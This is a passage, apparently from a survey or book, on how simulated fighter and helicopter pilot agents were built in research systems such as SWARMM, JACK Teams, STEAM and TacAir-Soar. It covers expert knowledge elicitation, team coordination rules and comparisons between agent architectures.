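Experts cannot describe everything they do. Norling's players said things like "move to the doorway", but their agents had to control the game with keystrokes and mouse movements. The players constantly corrected their aim and position without thinking about it. For this kind of skill, Norling recommends sources such as published data on human performance instead of interviews. She wrote the players' plans down to the lowest level at which they naturally spoke and used separate software for the rest. DSTO had divided the work between its pilot agents and the simulator in a similar way. The boundary between tactics and unconscious skill is not always clear. For example, when to begin a stern conversion is a tactical decision, but an experienced pilot may make it by eye.

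The critical decision method asks experts about unusual incidents, but they can recount only the ones they remember. Most fighter pilots have never fought another aircraft in war, so much of what they know about combat comes from exercises, where opponents follow safety rules and nobody fires live missiles at them. TDF asks analysts for risks and alternative storylines to help them imagine what could go wrong. Evertsz and colleagues consider this stage complete when there are enough storylines to describe the different ways a mission can play out, so the analyst has to judge how many are enough.

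Norling accepts that interviews cannot cover every scenario, but she hoped that an agent built from an expert's reasoning would still behave realistically in situations they had missed. This can work when the new situation calls for the same goals and distinctions. The lift ambush might transfer to another map with a lift and a second route to the top. On a map without lifts, an agent would need to know the purpose of the trick, which is to make a noise in one place and attack from another. Neither of Norling's two plans would include that idea unless she had written it in more general terms.

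Analysts often record a rule without its reason. "Turn in at 12 km" is correct for one speed and rate of turn, and an analyst who knows the reason can recalculate the distance for another aircraft. TDF's form has a field for a tactic's source, but a reference to a manual does not explain why the rule works. If the air force buys a longer-range missile, an analyst with only the rule has to go back to the pilots.

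Experts also disagree, sometimes without realising it. Both of Norling's players said that they left a fight when their health was low, but one meant below about 60 per cent and the other about 25 per cent. Norling discovered this only because she put the same questions to both. If she had assumed they meant the same thing, one of her two models would have been quite inaccurate. An average of about 43 per cent would have described neither player. She had noticed that players with completely different styles could achieve very similar scores, so she had no obvious reason to prefer either threshold. An analyst comparing two radars could model both kinds of pilot and check whether the same radar performs better with each.

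Gathering tactics this way takes up experts' time. Norling concedes that her repeated interviews may seem to take too much of it, but says that careful preparation can reduce their number. In *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)*, Strand, Gorton and colleagues (2023) still describe eliciting knowledge from experienced pilots as time-consuming, and say that the resulting models are often unsatisfactory because they are predictable and do not adapt. Instructors then have to watch the simulated aircraft and control them by hand, although qualified instructors are scarce and should be attending to the trainees. Strand and colleagues have an interest in stressing these problems, because they work at Norway's defence research establishment on an alternative, simulated pilots that learn their behaviour. Norling had no competing method to promote, and she too concluded that gathering the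 knowledge for a complex model of human behaviour would never be trivial.

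## How agents worked in teams and followed a commander

Norling's interviews produced the plans of individual players who fought alone. Fighter pilots usually fly in pairs or fours, and attack helicopters fly as a company of up to eight. Simulating them requires plans that fit together, even after the group loses an aircraft.

### Why messages between pilots are not enough

The simplest way to coordinate two agents is to give each its own plans and add messages where the plans depend on each other. For a pincer attack, the leader's plan might be to turn left and tell the wingman to turn right, and that message would trigger a plan in the wingman. If the message never arrives, the leader turns alone, but its plan still succeeds because it has turned and sent the message. A developer can add an acknowledgement and a time limit, then a plan for losing a wingman who has already acknowledged,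 then another for a wingman who sees the enemy turn away before the leader does. Each addition may need a matching plan in the other aircraft.

Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate through signals and road rules, but they are not a team. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) contrasted them with drivers who decide to travel as a convoy, which seems to act more like a single agent, with goals and intentions beyond those of its drivers. Lucas and Goss used the same example to explain what military simulation lacked. They wanted to model teams made up of other teams, acting together against an opponent.

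Four terms describe the teamwork that distinguishes a convoy from ordinary traffic. A *joint goal* is one that the members of a team share, each knowing that the others hold it too. A *team plan* is a procedure for reaching a joint goal, with steps for several members. A *role* is a part in a team plan that an agent can fill, such as the left arm of a pincer attack. A *sub-team* is a team within a larger team, and it can fill a role just as a single agent can.

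### Teams and sub-teams in SWARMM

In DSTO's air combat simulation SWARMM, teams consisted of sub-teams and adopted organisational structures. *Flying Together* (Tidhar, Heinze and Selvestrel, 1998) explains that a structure assigns each sub-team two kinds of responsibility, one for the mission and one for the control and coordination of the sub-teams.

Suppose four fighters escort a transport aircraft in two pairs, Red and Blue.

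| Responsibility | Red pair | Blue pair |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Attack approaching fighters | Stay with the transport |
| Control and coordination | Decide when both pairs turn back | Report the transport's position to Red |

If Red's leader loses its radar, Blue can take over the decision to turn back while both pairs keep their roles in the mission. A design that tied control of the mission to those roles would need a separate tactic for this case. With three ways to divide the mission and three ways to control it, an author would have to write nine combined tactics instead of six separate pieces.

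Tidhar and his co-authors also describe how communication varies with the method of control, and how one could reason about which structure suits a mission. A leader who directs every turn needs the radio constantly, far more than one who assigns roles and a start time, so the second method would suit a formation whose radios the enemy is jamming. As with manoeuvres, though, an agent can choose only among structures that someone has described to it.

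### A team as an agent in JACK

Tidhar wrote reports on *team-oriented programming* at AAII in 1993. In 1999, Hodgson, Rönnquist and Busetta, who worked for the makers of JACK, used the term for several approaches that describe an activity from the whole team's point of view. They presented a framework of this kind, SimpleTeam.

In the company's later extension, JACK Teams, the team is itself an agent with its own beliefs, goals and plans. A team plan lists the roles it needs, the members declare which roles they can fill, and the team chooses a member for each role when it adopts the plan. The team then gives each member a goal, and the member finds its own plan for that goal. If a member fails, that counts as a failed step in the team's plan, and the team can try another plan, much as a single agent does. It can also put another member in the role if an author has provided for it. Lucas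 and Goss had listed reassigning roles among the behaviours that would make simulated opponents more human.

Treating the team as an agent makes tactics easier to write, but a real formation has no mind apart from those of its pilots. If the enemy shoots down the leader's aircraft, the simulated team agent survives and can appoint a new leader at once. Real pilots would have to notice the loss, agree on who leads and say so over a radio that might not work. A modeller who wants to study that delay has to add it to the simulation, for instance by letting the team agent learn only what its members have reported.

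### Nine ways to lose a helicopter company

The alternative is to give every member its own picture of the team, with no central team agent. In *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, Tambe (1997) did this for simulated American helicopter companies. The simulated pilots ran on Soar, an architecture built on production rules. Its operators resemble BDI plans, with conditions for starting and stopping.

In a typical mission, the company flies to a holding area and waits while one or two scouts check the position from which it will attack. The scouts then call the others forward. In the first version, each simulated pilot had its own operators, and programmers added coordination plans by hand, such as one that made a scout report back. This worked with two or three pilots. As companies grew and the human pilots who advised the project asked for more complicated missions, coordination repeatedly broke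 down in the exercises of 1995 and 1996. Tambe lists nine of these breakdowns and explains how his later system, STEAM, dealt with each.

| What happened | How STEAM dealt with it |
|---|---|
| The commander broke off a fight and flew home alone | It must make the end of the fight known to the company before it leaves |
| The only scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report | The others infer that scouting has failed and return to base |
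| One pilot processed its orders early and set off by itself | Nobody starts until everyone has committed to the mission |
| Only a scout reached the holding area; it scouted anyway, then waited for a company that no longer existed | The scout infers that the mission has failed and returns to base |
| The orders gave nobody the scouting role, and the company waited indefinitely | A sub-team that can scout volunteers |
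| Members lost the commander's instructions because they were busy | Members must confirm their commitment before acting |
| A pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling anyone, and the company planned a needless detour | The pilot must tell the others that the detour is now irrelevant |
| Every helicopter ran out of ammunition, but the company did not conclude that its attack was over | Members combine their reports and infer that they cannot continue |
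| Two companies shared radio channels, and one of them lost its first message and hung | The leader repeats a message until it gets a response |

Tambe's group first patched these failures by adding more special-purpose plans. They had no method for anticipating failures, so they could write a plan for one only after it had occurred in a run. New failures kept appearing as the missions grew.

### General rules of teamwork

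STEAM replaced most of the patches with 283 general rules based on Cohen and Levesque's theory of joint intentions. Under this theory, a team member that privately discovers that a joint goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant may not simply drop the goal, as a single-minded agent acting alone would. It must make the discovery a *mutual belief*, which means that everyone believes it, everyone believes that the others believe it, and so on. This requirement would have stopped the commander from flying home without telling the others.

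The team takes on a joint goal through a similar exchange. The leader broadcasts a request, each member replies in turn, and the joint goal exists once all have committed. A subordinate that would have chosen differently follows the leader's choice, because STEAM does not support negotiation.

The rules also need to know how a team's activity depends on its members. For this, a designer uses three relations.

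| Relation | Meaning | Helicopter example |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The activity needs every role | Some scout while the others wait |
| OR | The activity needs at least one role | Any pilot with ammunition can continue the attack |
| Dependency | One member's role needs another's | Everyone in formation follows the lead helicopter |

Suppose the lead helicopter crashes. Everyone depends on it, so the loss of one role has stopped the whole activity. The members form a new joint goal, to repair the team, and work through four steps:

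1. Each member looks for agents or sub-teams able to take over the role.
2. It rules out any whose present duties are already critical to the team.
3. A remaining candidate announces that it will take the role.
4. The new leader drops its old duties.

If nobody can take the role, the team treats its activity as a complete failure. In the helicopter domain, the team then decides together to fly home, so no pilot leaves without the rest. This happened when the scout in the table crashed. Tambe says that no repair was possible in that case, whereas a human commander might have sent an attack helicopter forward to look. STEAM matches members to roles using domain-specific knowledge, so the substitutions it can find depend on what somebody has recorded about each aircraft.

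### Deciding when to use the radio

If every member announced every start and finish, the radio would carry little else, and a helicopter that transmits near the enemy takes a risk. STEAM therefore weighs each message. Let *B* be the benefit of ending an activity together, *C*<sub>c</sub> the cost of a message, *C*<sub>mt</sub> the cost of ending the activity out of step, and τ the probability that the others do not already know. The expected value of speaking is *B* − *C*<sub>c</sub>, and the expected value of silence is *B* − τ*C*<sub>mt</sub>. The agent speaks if

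$$\tau\,C_{mt} > C_c$$

In an example with invented numbers, a message has a cost of 1. If a pilot passes a landmark in clear air, τ might be 0.1 and the cost of confusion 5. Their product is 0.5, which is less than the message cost, so the pilot keeps quiet. In haze τ might rise to 0.6, which raises the product to 3, and the pilot reports the landmark. An enemy tank on the route is worth reporting even in clear air, because a confusion cost of 50 with τ at 0.1 gives 5. STEAM itself used only low, medium and high values, and Tambe's group set the costs from knowledge of the domain.

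A pilot may also be unsure whether the tank is a threat at all. If δ is the probability that it is, and *C*<sub>n</sub> the nuisance of a false alarm, the condition becomes

$$\delta\,\tau\,C_{mt} > C_c + (1-\delta)\,C_n$$

When δ is low and false alarms are harmful, the agent can send a weaker message that reports a threat without calling off the activity.

Tambe compared three versions of a four-helicopter team under six sets of conditions. A "balanced" team used the full calculation, a "cautious" team always communicated, and a "reckless" team communicated only when the stakes were high. The balanced team completed its mission in all six. It sent fewer messages when the penalty for using the radio rose and more when visibility was poor. The cautious team also succeeded but sent ten to twenty times as many messages, and with more than six helicopters its simulation ran slower than real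 time. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position. In a second domain, where armed helicopters escorted transports carrying troops, a reckless team managed with one or two messages but went wrong when Tambe made the transports late for the rendezvous.

### How general the rules were

Tambe reused all 283 coordination rules for the transport mission, with teams of up to 16 pilots, and wrote no new ones. In simulated robot soccer he could use only 110 of them, or 38 per cent, because the players often could not tell that a team-mate had failed, for example in making a pass, and so had little use for rules about handling a failed role. A helicopter's failure is easy to detect because the simulator shows that it has crashed. A fighter pilot whose wingman has lost radar contact is more like the soccer players, because that failure is harder to notice.

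The rules also made tactics easier to change. When the human pilots wanted the company to fly round enemy vehicles it met on the way instead of over them, the programmers added the evasive manoeuvres and one condition under which the flight plan became unachievable. STEAM ensured that the whole company changed course even if only one pilot had seen the enemy. Tambe estimates that reproducing STEAM's behaviour by hand would have taken hundreds of special cases. Each of the company's 17 team activities would need two operators to set up a commitment and one to end it, for a total of 51, not counting those for deciding when to stay silent.

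That figure is his own estimate, and nobody built the hand-written version for comparison. Tambe also tested STEAM against the failures that had prompted it, so its success there shows that the rules cover known cases. Better evidence comes from about ten military exercises in which human pilots set the missions and gave the agents favourable evaluations. STEAM's rules covered only coordination. Each attack pilot agent had 1,575 rules, and more than four-fifths of them concerned helicopters, tactics and terrain.

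### Noticing a mistake by watching team-mates

To estimate τ, STEAM assumes that helicopters flying together see the same things. This assumption saves many messages but is sometimes wrong. *The Role of Agent-Modeling in Agent Robustness* (Kaminka, Tambe and Hopper, 1998) describes three helicopters that were to fly to a landmark, where two would land and wait while the third scouted ahead. One of the two missed the landmark because its sensor failed, and it flew on towards the enemy with the scout, although it could see that the third helicopter had landed. In another run, a helicopter that had not received its proper orders hovered at the base while the others left without it.

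Kaminka and colleagues had collected dozens of such reports in three years. Designers could usually correct a failure easily after it happened, but they could not foresee it. The human pilots who advised them had expected the agents to use some common sense in such situations.

Their remedy, Socially Attentive Monitoring (SAM), has an agent infer what its team-mates are doing from their movements and compare this with its own plan. The agent that missed the landmark finds that it is flying the route while the others are following the plan to wait. STEAM requires all team members to be in the same team activity, so the difference must mean something has gone wrong.

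SAM then works out what the others must believe. They would have stopped flying the route because they either met an enemy or reached the landmark, and the plan to wait starts when they reach the landmark. The agent therefore adopts the belief that the team has reached the landmark, which makes its own plan to wait usable.

To test this, the researchers let each of the three helicopters either see or miss the landmark, which gives eight combinations, and ran SAM on a scout and then on an attacker. Of the 16 runs, 14 contained at least one failure, and SAM resolved 11 of those 14. The test covers one kind of failure at one kind of landmark, so it gives little evidence of how SAM would handle the dozens of others. SAM also assumes that a sensor may miss things but never reports something that is not there. So if two helicopters landed at the wrong hill, the third could conclude that it had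 missed the landmark and join them. An agent can interpret its team-mates' movements this way only because it has the same plans.

### What travels with an order

Teams also belong to a hierarchy, and orders connect its levels. A BDI subordinate can receive an order as a goal, as when the patrol aircraft is told to identify a vessel. The subordinate chooses its own plan and reports the result, so the commander does not need to know how it works.

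*Intelligent Agents for the Synthetic Battlefield* describes helicopter companies in which a person played the battalion commander and agents played everyone under that commander.

1. The battalion commander sends each company commander an order that names a route, a holding area, a position to attack from and an area in which to destroy enemy forces.
2. The company commander plans an approach that keeps the helicopters hidden without adding too much distance.
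3. It briefs this plan back to the battalion commander, who can reject it.
4. After approval, it sends an order to the pilots, who pick out their tasks and roles.
5. When the scouts report where the enemy is, the company commander works out new firing positions and sends them to the pilots.

The order in this example contains a task and an immediate purpose, to destroy the forces in a given area. How useful a purpose is depends on what the subordinate can do with it. Suppose a commander orders a pair of fighters to shoot down two enemy escorts so that a strike aircraft can get past. If the escorts turn for home, the strike aircraft is safe from them, but a pair that received only the task may chase the escorts for 100 km and leave the strike aircraft unprotected.

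The theory of joint intentions can represent the missing reason for an order as a clause *q* attached to a joint goal. The team may drop the goal once its members mutually believe that *q* is false. Here *q* would be "the escorts threaten the strike aircraft". A BDI author could get the same effect by making *q* a maintenance condition on the plan to attack. In either case, the agent has the purpose only as a condition that somebody has written. If *q* became false, the agent would give up the chase and have nothing further to do, whereas a human pilot who knows why the order was given could also see that a different enemy aircraft, which nobody mentioned, had become the real threat.

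### Rules of engagement

Commanders also issue *rules of engagement*, which limit when a force may use its weapons, for example only after identifying the target by sight or after the other side has fired. In 2007, Rick Evertsz, who later worked on the Tactics Development Framework, and his colleagues published work on modelling these rules in computer-generated forces.

If twelve plans in a BDI agent's library end with a shot, the designer can add a rule about when to fire to all twelve context conditions, but someone may later add a thirteenth plan without it. It is safer to make every attack use a single weapon-release plan that tests the rule against a belief. The commander can then change the rule for the whole force with one message.

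But the single plan checks the rule too late. An agent that is no longer allowed to fire before seeing its target could still choose a long-range attack, fly it for 20 seconds and find out only at the last step that it may not shoot. The rule therefore has to affect the choice of tactic as well as the shot, so the author must again review every plan.

Rules that depend on a team are harder still. Suppose an aircraft may fire if the enemy has fired on its formation. The enemy launches a missile at the leader, but the wingman is looking the other way and so has no belief about the launch. Whether the wingman holds its fire depends on whether the leader's plans include telling it. In STEAM's terms, it also depends on whether the leader assumes that the wingman saw the launch.

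### Commanders that planned ahead

Tambe's pilots coordinated well within their orders, but the situation often changed so that the orders no longer made sense. In *Flexible Group Behavior*, Hill, Gratch and Rosenbloom attribute the pilots' trouble with such changes to their reactive design. An agent that chooses each step only on reaching it has no record of its future steps or what they depend on, so it cannot tell when new information will prevent a later step.

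The commander agents kept a record of how the tasks in a plan depended on each other. Each task has preconditions and effects, and the planner marks which effect supplies which precondition. For example, a helicopter company can move to its battle position only if it has fuel at the forward assembly area, but a supply company's plan moves that fuel to headquarters. Because the commander holds both plans in memory, it can detect that the supply plan would remove the fuel the helicopter company needs.

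The planner also records why it chose a course of action. A commander that sends its company in a fast column because it believes the route is clear can reverse that choice when a report of enemy forces arrives. In one run, a commander learned of air defences on the path ahead, planned another route and avoided them.

An early version took part in a 1997 exercise called the Synthetic Theater of War. About 500 computers simulated some 5,000 vehicles, aircraft and soldiers for 48 hours. All three of the Army's deep attack missions needed new plans at the last minute because the enemy was not where the planners had expected. The official count was 82 enemy units destroyed and three helicopters lost. Nobody ran the same missions with scripted forces, so the ratio is hard to interpret.

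Commanders that planned well could still ignore each other. In one run, a commander watched a neighbouring company fly towards an enemy unit that the company had not detected, and sent no warning. Hill and colleagues then gave the planner *social stances*, settings that determine which conflicts between plans a commander considers and whose plan it may change. A helpful commander tries to resolve conflicts with its neighbour, and in a later run it sent the warning. A deferential commander treats its superior's order as a fixed part of a larger plan, and may change only the parts it has added. If the order has to change, the superior must revise it and send it again.

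This describes a subordinate's freedom more clearly than a goal alone does. It also required someone to describe by hand every task, its preconditions and the ways to break it into smaller tasks. Hill and colleagues say this took so long that there were still only a limited number of cases of successful replanning. The missions went well mostly when the enemy was roughly where the commanders expected it.

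In one run, a scout spotted a few tanks near the battle position but missed the main force beyond it. The company destroyed the tanks and returned home. The commander had planned properly for the enemy it believed was there, but it could not infer that such a small unit must be part of a larger force. On other occasions, a company waited indefinitely for a report from a scout that had crashed. Tambe's pilots already had rules for giving up on a lost scout, and Hill and colleagues proposed adding the same rules to the commanders, which did not yet have them.

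## How TacAir-Soar's rule-based pilots differed

TacAir-Soar, which researchers at the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California began developing in 1992, was the fixed-wing counterpart of the helicopter pilots and commanders in those American exercises. Its simulated pilots did much the same job as the BDI agents in DSTO's SWARMM, but their tactics were written as if-then rules. The pilots ran on Soar, the architecture that Tambe's helicopter pilots used and the basis of a proposed theory of human thought.

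### How a Soar agent decides

A *production rule* is an if-then rule that fires whenever its conditions match the program's *working memory*, the store of facts it currently holds. An *operator* is something the agent can choose to do, large or small, such as intercepting an aircraft or turning left. In simplified form, a Soar agent makes each decision like this:

1. New radar data and radio messages enter working memory.
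2. All the rules whose conditions match fire together. Some draw conclusions, which may make further rules fire. Others propose operators or compare the operators that have been proposed.
3. When no more rules can fire, Soar uses the comparisons to select one operator.
4. Further rules carry out the operator by changing working memory or sending commands to the aircraft.
5. If the comparisons do not settle the choice, or no rule can carry out the selected operator, the agent has reached an *impasse*. Soar creates a sub-goal of resolving it, and the cycle continues inside that sub-goal.

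Suppose a simulated fighter detects a hostile aircraft 50 km away. One rule proposes firing a long-range missile, and another proposes turning away. A third rule makes firing the better choice whenever the fighter's missile outranges the enemy's. All three rules run before Soar selects an action, so their order in the file does not matter. Without the third rule, the two proposals would tie and the agent would reach an impasse.

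Jones, Tambe and colleagues (1993), in *Intelligent Automated Agents for Flight Training Simulators*, describe an early pilot that used impasses to break its work into parts. When it reached an impasse because it could not carry out "intercept" in a single step, it entered a sub-goal and chose a missile to fire. That led to a sub-goal about manoeuvres, and eventually to a heading or stick movement. The pilot had 13 to 17 types of goal, depending on the simulator, and could have as many as 12 goals active at once. Each type had its own group of operators, called a *problem space*. If the aircraft received a new radar, a programmer could change only the radar's problem space.

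### The two cycles compared

| | BDI agent in dMARS or JACK | Soar agent |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts a choice | An event, such as a new goal, a changed belief or a message | Any contents of working memory that match a rule |
| Where goals come from | Steps in plans, and events from outside | Impasses, and goals that rules record in working memory |
| How the agent picks an option | Written order, precedence or a meta-level plan | Rules that compare the options |
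| What it is committed to | The plans on its intention stacks | One selected operator for each goal in a single stack |
| When it reopens a choice | When a step or maintenance condition fails | When the operator's termination conditions match |
| What happens if nothing applies | The goal fails, and the failure moves up the stack | An impasse, with a sub-goal of resolving it |

A Soar agent matches its rules against everything in working memory, so it does not need the event queue that begins each turn of the BDI cycle in the survey *BDI Agent Architectures*. Suppose a pilot should attack a hostile aircraft if its wingman is in formation. A BDI author might write a plan triggered by the detection of the aircraft, with the wingman's presence as its context condition. If the pilot detects the aircraft while the wingman is away, the plan is not applicable and the agent drops the event. When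 the wingman returns 20 seconds later, the pilot will not reconsider the attack unless the author also wrote a plan triggered by the return. A Soar rule with the same two conditions would propose the attack as soon as both were true, in either order.

But the Soar rule can also match when its author did not expect it to, for instance after the pair has turned for home, so the author has to add conditions that exclude those moments. A BDI trigger limits when the agent considers a plan at all, so the author has fewer such moments to think about.

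Soar also withdraws conclusions that no longer hold, a feature called *truth maintenance*. If a rule marks an enemy as within missile range because it is less than 30 km away, that conclusion disappears when the distance grows to 31 km, along with any proposal that depends on it. In the panel discussion that Georgeff and colleagues published, Tambe named truth maintenance as something BDI systems seemed to lack. A BDI programmer would have to write code to update the stored belief. Soar's truth maintenance does not cover facts that an operator deliberately stores, such as a record that the pilot has been told to hold fire. Those facts stay in working memory until something removes them.

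The last row of the table matters most when a mission departs from what its authors expected. The patrol aircraft, in haze and short of fuel, had no applicable plan, so its goal failed. A Soar agent with the same knowledge would instead reach an impasse, which creates a sub-goal. Rules written for that sub-goal could work out how short a pass the remaining fuel allowed. Without such rules, the agent would only reach another impasse inside the first. Impasses give programmers a general place to put knowledge about what to do when the usual methods run out, but programmers still have to supply it. A BDI author can do something similar with a final plan that has no context condition.

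### A new order in flight

In 1998 a TacAir-Soar pilot flew as wingman to a person in an F-16 simulator. Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison, in *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, report that the human leader used imprecise vocabulary and the wingman drifted out of sight. The leader then ordered it to turn to heading 270. The wingman acknowledged the order but asked the leader to authenticate, because the procedures required pilots to verify unknown directives with a code. It held its course until the leader gave the right reply, then turned and rejoined.

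The rules and plans below are an invented reconstruction of how each design could produce this behaviour.

| Stage | Soar | JACK |
|---|---|---|
| The order arrives | It enters working memory | It becomes an event |
| The agent finds options | One rule proposes the turn; another proposes asking for the code | Two plans match: "obey", for verified orders, and "check, then obey", for unverified ones |
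| It chooses | A third rule ranks asking above obeying any unverified order | Only "check, then obey" is applicable |
| The right code arrives | The order is now verified, so the agent selects the turn | The plan moves to its next step, which is to follow the order |

The designs differ more when somebody adds a new kind of order, such as a change of altitude. In Soar, the third rule already covers it if the new operator is labelled as obeying an order. In JACK, the author has to repeat the check in each new plan or send every order through one plan that makes it, as with the rules of engagement. But a pilot can see the whole procedure by reading the JACK plan from top to bottom, whereas in Soar it is spread over several rules and the reader has to work out which ones will fire together.

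Soar and dMARS also handle larger changes of orders differently. If a Soar agent flying a strike is ordered to abandon its target and defend a tanker aircraft, it replaces the operator for the strike with one for the defence. The sub-goals under the strike exist only to carry it out, so they disappear at the same time. In dMARS the order starts a new intention, and the strike continues alongside it unless a plan's author has arranged to suspend or drop it. The patrol aircraft had this problem when two of its intentions could both control its steering.

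A single stack has its own drawback, which Jones and colleagues discussed in 1993: some of a pilot's goals are not subgoals of one another. Intercepting an enemy calls for closing the distance quickly, while surviving calls for staying out of range. After firing a missile, a pilot may satisfy both goals by turning hard enough to avoid getting too close, but gently enough to keep its radar on the target. Their agent could not yet do this. A dMARS agent could hold the two goals as separate intentions, but in either system someone would have to write the calculation that combines them into one turn.

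### Storing the reason for a tactic

The early TacAir-Soar pilot attacked an aircraft that held a steady course and carried no weapons that could threaten it. The pilot attacked in three phases, first with a long-range missile, then with a medium-range missile and finally with a short-range missile fired from behind. In each phase it had to get into position for the next missile, assuming that the current one would miss. To finish behind the target, it needed *lateral separation*, a sideways distance from the target's flight path, as in the stern conversion described earlier.

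Jones and colleagues encoded the reason for the pilot to keep a certain distance, which is that the fighter needs room to turn in behind the target, instead of a rule that specified the distance. The pilot could then get back on course for the short-range shot even if it had missed its chance to fire the medium-range missile. The researchers expected good variations on a tactic to emerge in situations that nobody had programmed, and thought the agent could eventually explain its decisions.

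An agent that knew the reason for the fixed turning distance in the invented interview could correct that distance for a slower target. It would need the geometry and an instruction to use the target's speed. A BDI plan could use the same calculation. Soar suits this kind of knowledge because a sub-goal is a natural place to work something out, but either design can include it.

The 1993 results are too narrow to show the limits of the approach. The simulated pilot completed its attack only against a target that neither manoeuvred nor fired back, and its builders had implemented only part of a fight against an aggressive opponent. The next stage required it to infer from radar data that an enemy had probably fired a missile, the kind of inference that DSTO's agents also had difficulty making.

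Six years later the emphasis had changed, and *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) described the deployed system's innovation as "primarily a matter of scale and integration". TacAir-Soar could fly most of the missions that the American military flies in fixed-wing aircraft. Its developers linked the rules behind its behaviour to doctrine, other documents and interviews with experts. DSTO built its plans from the same sources, so much of TacAir-Soar's breadth probably came from similarly patient work.

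### Why the deployed pilots did not learn

Soar has a learning mechanism called *chunking*, which can create a new rule when an agent resolves an impasse, using the facts that led to the answer. If a pilot works out the right lateral separation for a certain target, the new rule supplies the answer the next time the same facts arise, without a sub-goal. Chunking saves time much as a BDI plan library does, but the program writes the rules itself instead of relying on plans written by a person.

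The project's 1993 goals included simulated pilots that learned from experience, and its builders listed the ease of adding learning among Soar's advantages. The 1999 account does not list learning among the abilities that the deployed system combined, which included carrying out complex plans, coordinating with people, keeping track of the situation and accepting new orders. According to Nielsen and colleagues, TacAir-Soar improved when its program managers attended debriefings and asked pilots what they wanted from it. The deployed system therefore does not appear to have used chunking, Soar's learning mechanism, in any important way.

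There are good reasons to leave chunking, Soar's learning mechanism, out of a training system. An instructor who has approved an opponent's behaviour will not want it to change afterwards. The developers also relied on tracing each rule back to a document or an interview, which they could not do in the same way for a rule the program had made. Chunking stores the results of reasoning that an agent can already do, so a pilot that flew mainly by selecting prepared operators would have gained some speed from it but few new tactics.

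### The 1997 exercise and what followed

TacAir-Soar's largest test was the Synthetic Theater of War exercise in October 1997, in which the simulated helicopter commanders also took part. Jones and colleagues report that TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft for 48 continuous hours. This is strong evidence that the system could fly many kinds of mission and run for a long time, but it is little evidence of whether the pilots' decisions were as good as those of human crews.

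Earlier trials had already shown that unexpected situations could cause problems for TacAir-Soar's pilots. In demonstrations for the US Navy they performed well against expert human pilots, but the rules limited the manoeuvres the humans could use. During a larger exercise in November 1994, they shot down human pilots in simulators more than once. They were also shot down by missile batteries that their developers had not known about, and met human pilots who behaved in ways the developers had not expected.

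In RoadRunner, a training exercise for American fighter crews in July 1998, TacAir-Soar aircraft flew over 200 sorties in five days, mostly to suppress air defences or attack airfields. They joined formations with people in simulators, who were supposed to protect them, but the plan often failed once a formation entered enemy territory. If the human escorts didn't keep enemy fighters away, the TacAir-Soar pilots had to give up their missions and fight. Ground defences that nobody had suppressed would then probably destroy the strike aircraft that followed.

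In the first two days, the TacAir-Soar aircraft shot down more enemy aircraft than the trainees did. Nielsen and colleagues treat this as proof of flexibility, but concede that the agents were too busy chasing fighters to do their own jobs. By the third day the trainees were doing about as well as the agents, and by the end of the week they protected the agents' strike aircraft so well that these almost always reached their targets. The agents' ability to switch from attack to self-defence was useful, but it is harder to judge whether they switched too readily, because a human strike pilot under attack might also have abandoned the target.

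Nielsen and colleagues also report that a pilot who had lost his leader mistakenly joined up with a TacAir-Soar aircraft and flew with it for some distance. They offer this as evidence that its behaviour was hard to tell from a person's. The incident shows that the aircraft flew believably, but formation flying tests few of a pilot's decisions. The high-quality cockpit displays also revealed jerky flight corrections that less careful observers had missed. The agents manoeuvred to avoid missiles but could not yet use decoys or jamming.

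Nielsen was president of Soar Technology, the company set up to bring these agents into military use, and the paper's other authors had helped the Air Force adopt them. Still, they report failures as well as successes, and the trainees improved over the week, which is what a training exercise is meant to achieve.

Once it had a mission, TacAir-Soar could react to threats, coordinate with other aircraft and answer the radio without an operator's intervention. In a second event that year, human controllers directed it by voice through speech recognition software, and new pilots could lead a simulated wingman into combat after five minutes' practice with the vocabulary. The software was a clear advance on the recognisers DSTO had tried for its tower simulator. It worked partly because military pilots already use a small set of standard phrases. The agents could not understand instructions outside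 that vocabulary.

### How much the two families share

Tambe, who had worked with Soar for twelve years, argued in the panel discussion that Soar was fully compatible with the BDI model. He matched their parts in this way:

| BDI term | Equivalent in Soar |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | Information in the current state |
| Desires | Goals, including those that come from sub-goals |
| Intentions | Selected operators |
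| Commitment strategy | The conditions that end an operator |

On this reading, a Soar programmer can build any of Rao and Georgeff's three kinds of commitment by choosing the conditions that end an operator. Selecting an operator also acts like Bratman's filter, because it limits the options the agent considers in the sub-goal below it.

Tambe thought BDI and Soar agents differed mainly in where their ideas came from. BDI researchers justified their designs by logic and philosophy, and tried to understand the principles before building a system. Soar researchers appealed to psychology and practical experience, and learned some of the principles from systems they had already built. He complained that the two communities knew too little about each other's work and risked reinventing it. His own STEAM was an exception, since it put a philosophical theory of joint intentions into Soar's rules.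 Pollack agreed that the approaches could be combined, and suggested that chunking could help a BDI agent work out more efficiently how to reach its goals.

After TacAir-Soar had been in use for several years, Jones and Wray (2006) compared four agent frameworks in *Comparative Analysis of Frameworks for Knowledge-Intensive Intelligent Agents*. They looked at how each framework handles commitment and reconsideration, and which kinds of knowledge and processes it supports directly. They argued that a common vocabulary makes it easier to see similarities between frameworks and to apply a result from one to another. Their emphasis on direct support is useful because it shows what a programmer would have to add. A programmer can make a JACK agent withdraw outdated beliefs, or make a Soar agent follow a fixed sequence of steps, but in each case has to build something that the other system provides.

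These comparisons cover only design. Tambe noted that PRS, dMARS and Soar had all been applied to air combat simulation, but nobody appears to have published a contest between SWARMM's agents and TacAir-Soar's. The result would have been hard to interpret, because the pilots would have needed the same aircraft, weapons, sensors and tactics, and an analyst would still have had to separate the effect of the architecture from the skill of the people who wrote the rules and plans.

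### CoJACK and human limits

By default, a JACK pilot remembers everything it has stored, and its modeller has to add any human delay to its reactions. Soar researchers had earlier been concerned about human limits too, and in 1993 Jones and colleagues wanted pilots with limited attention, whose thinking suffered during hard turns. CoJACK, a later extension of JACK, builds human limits into the agent.

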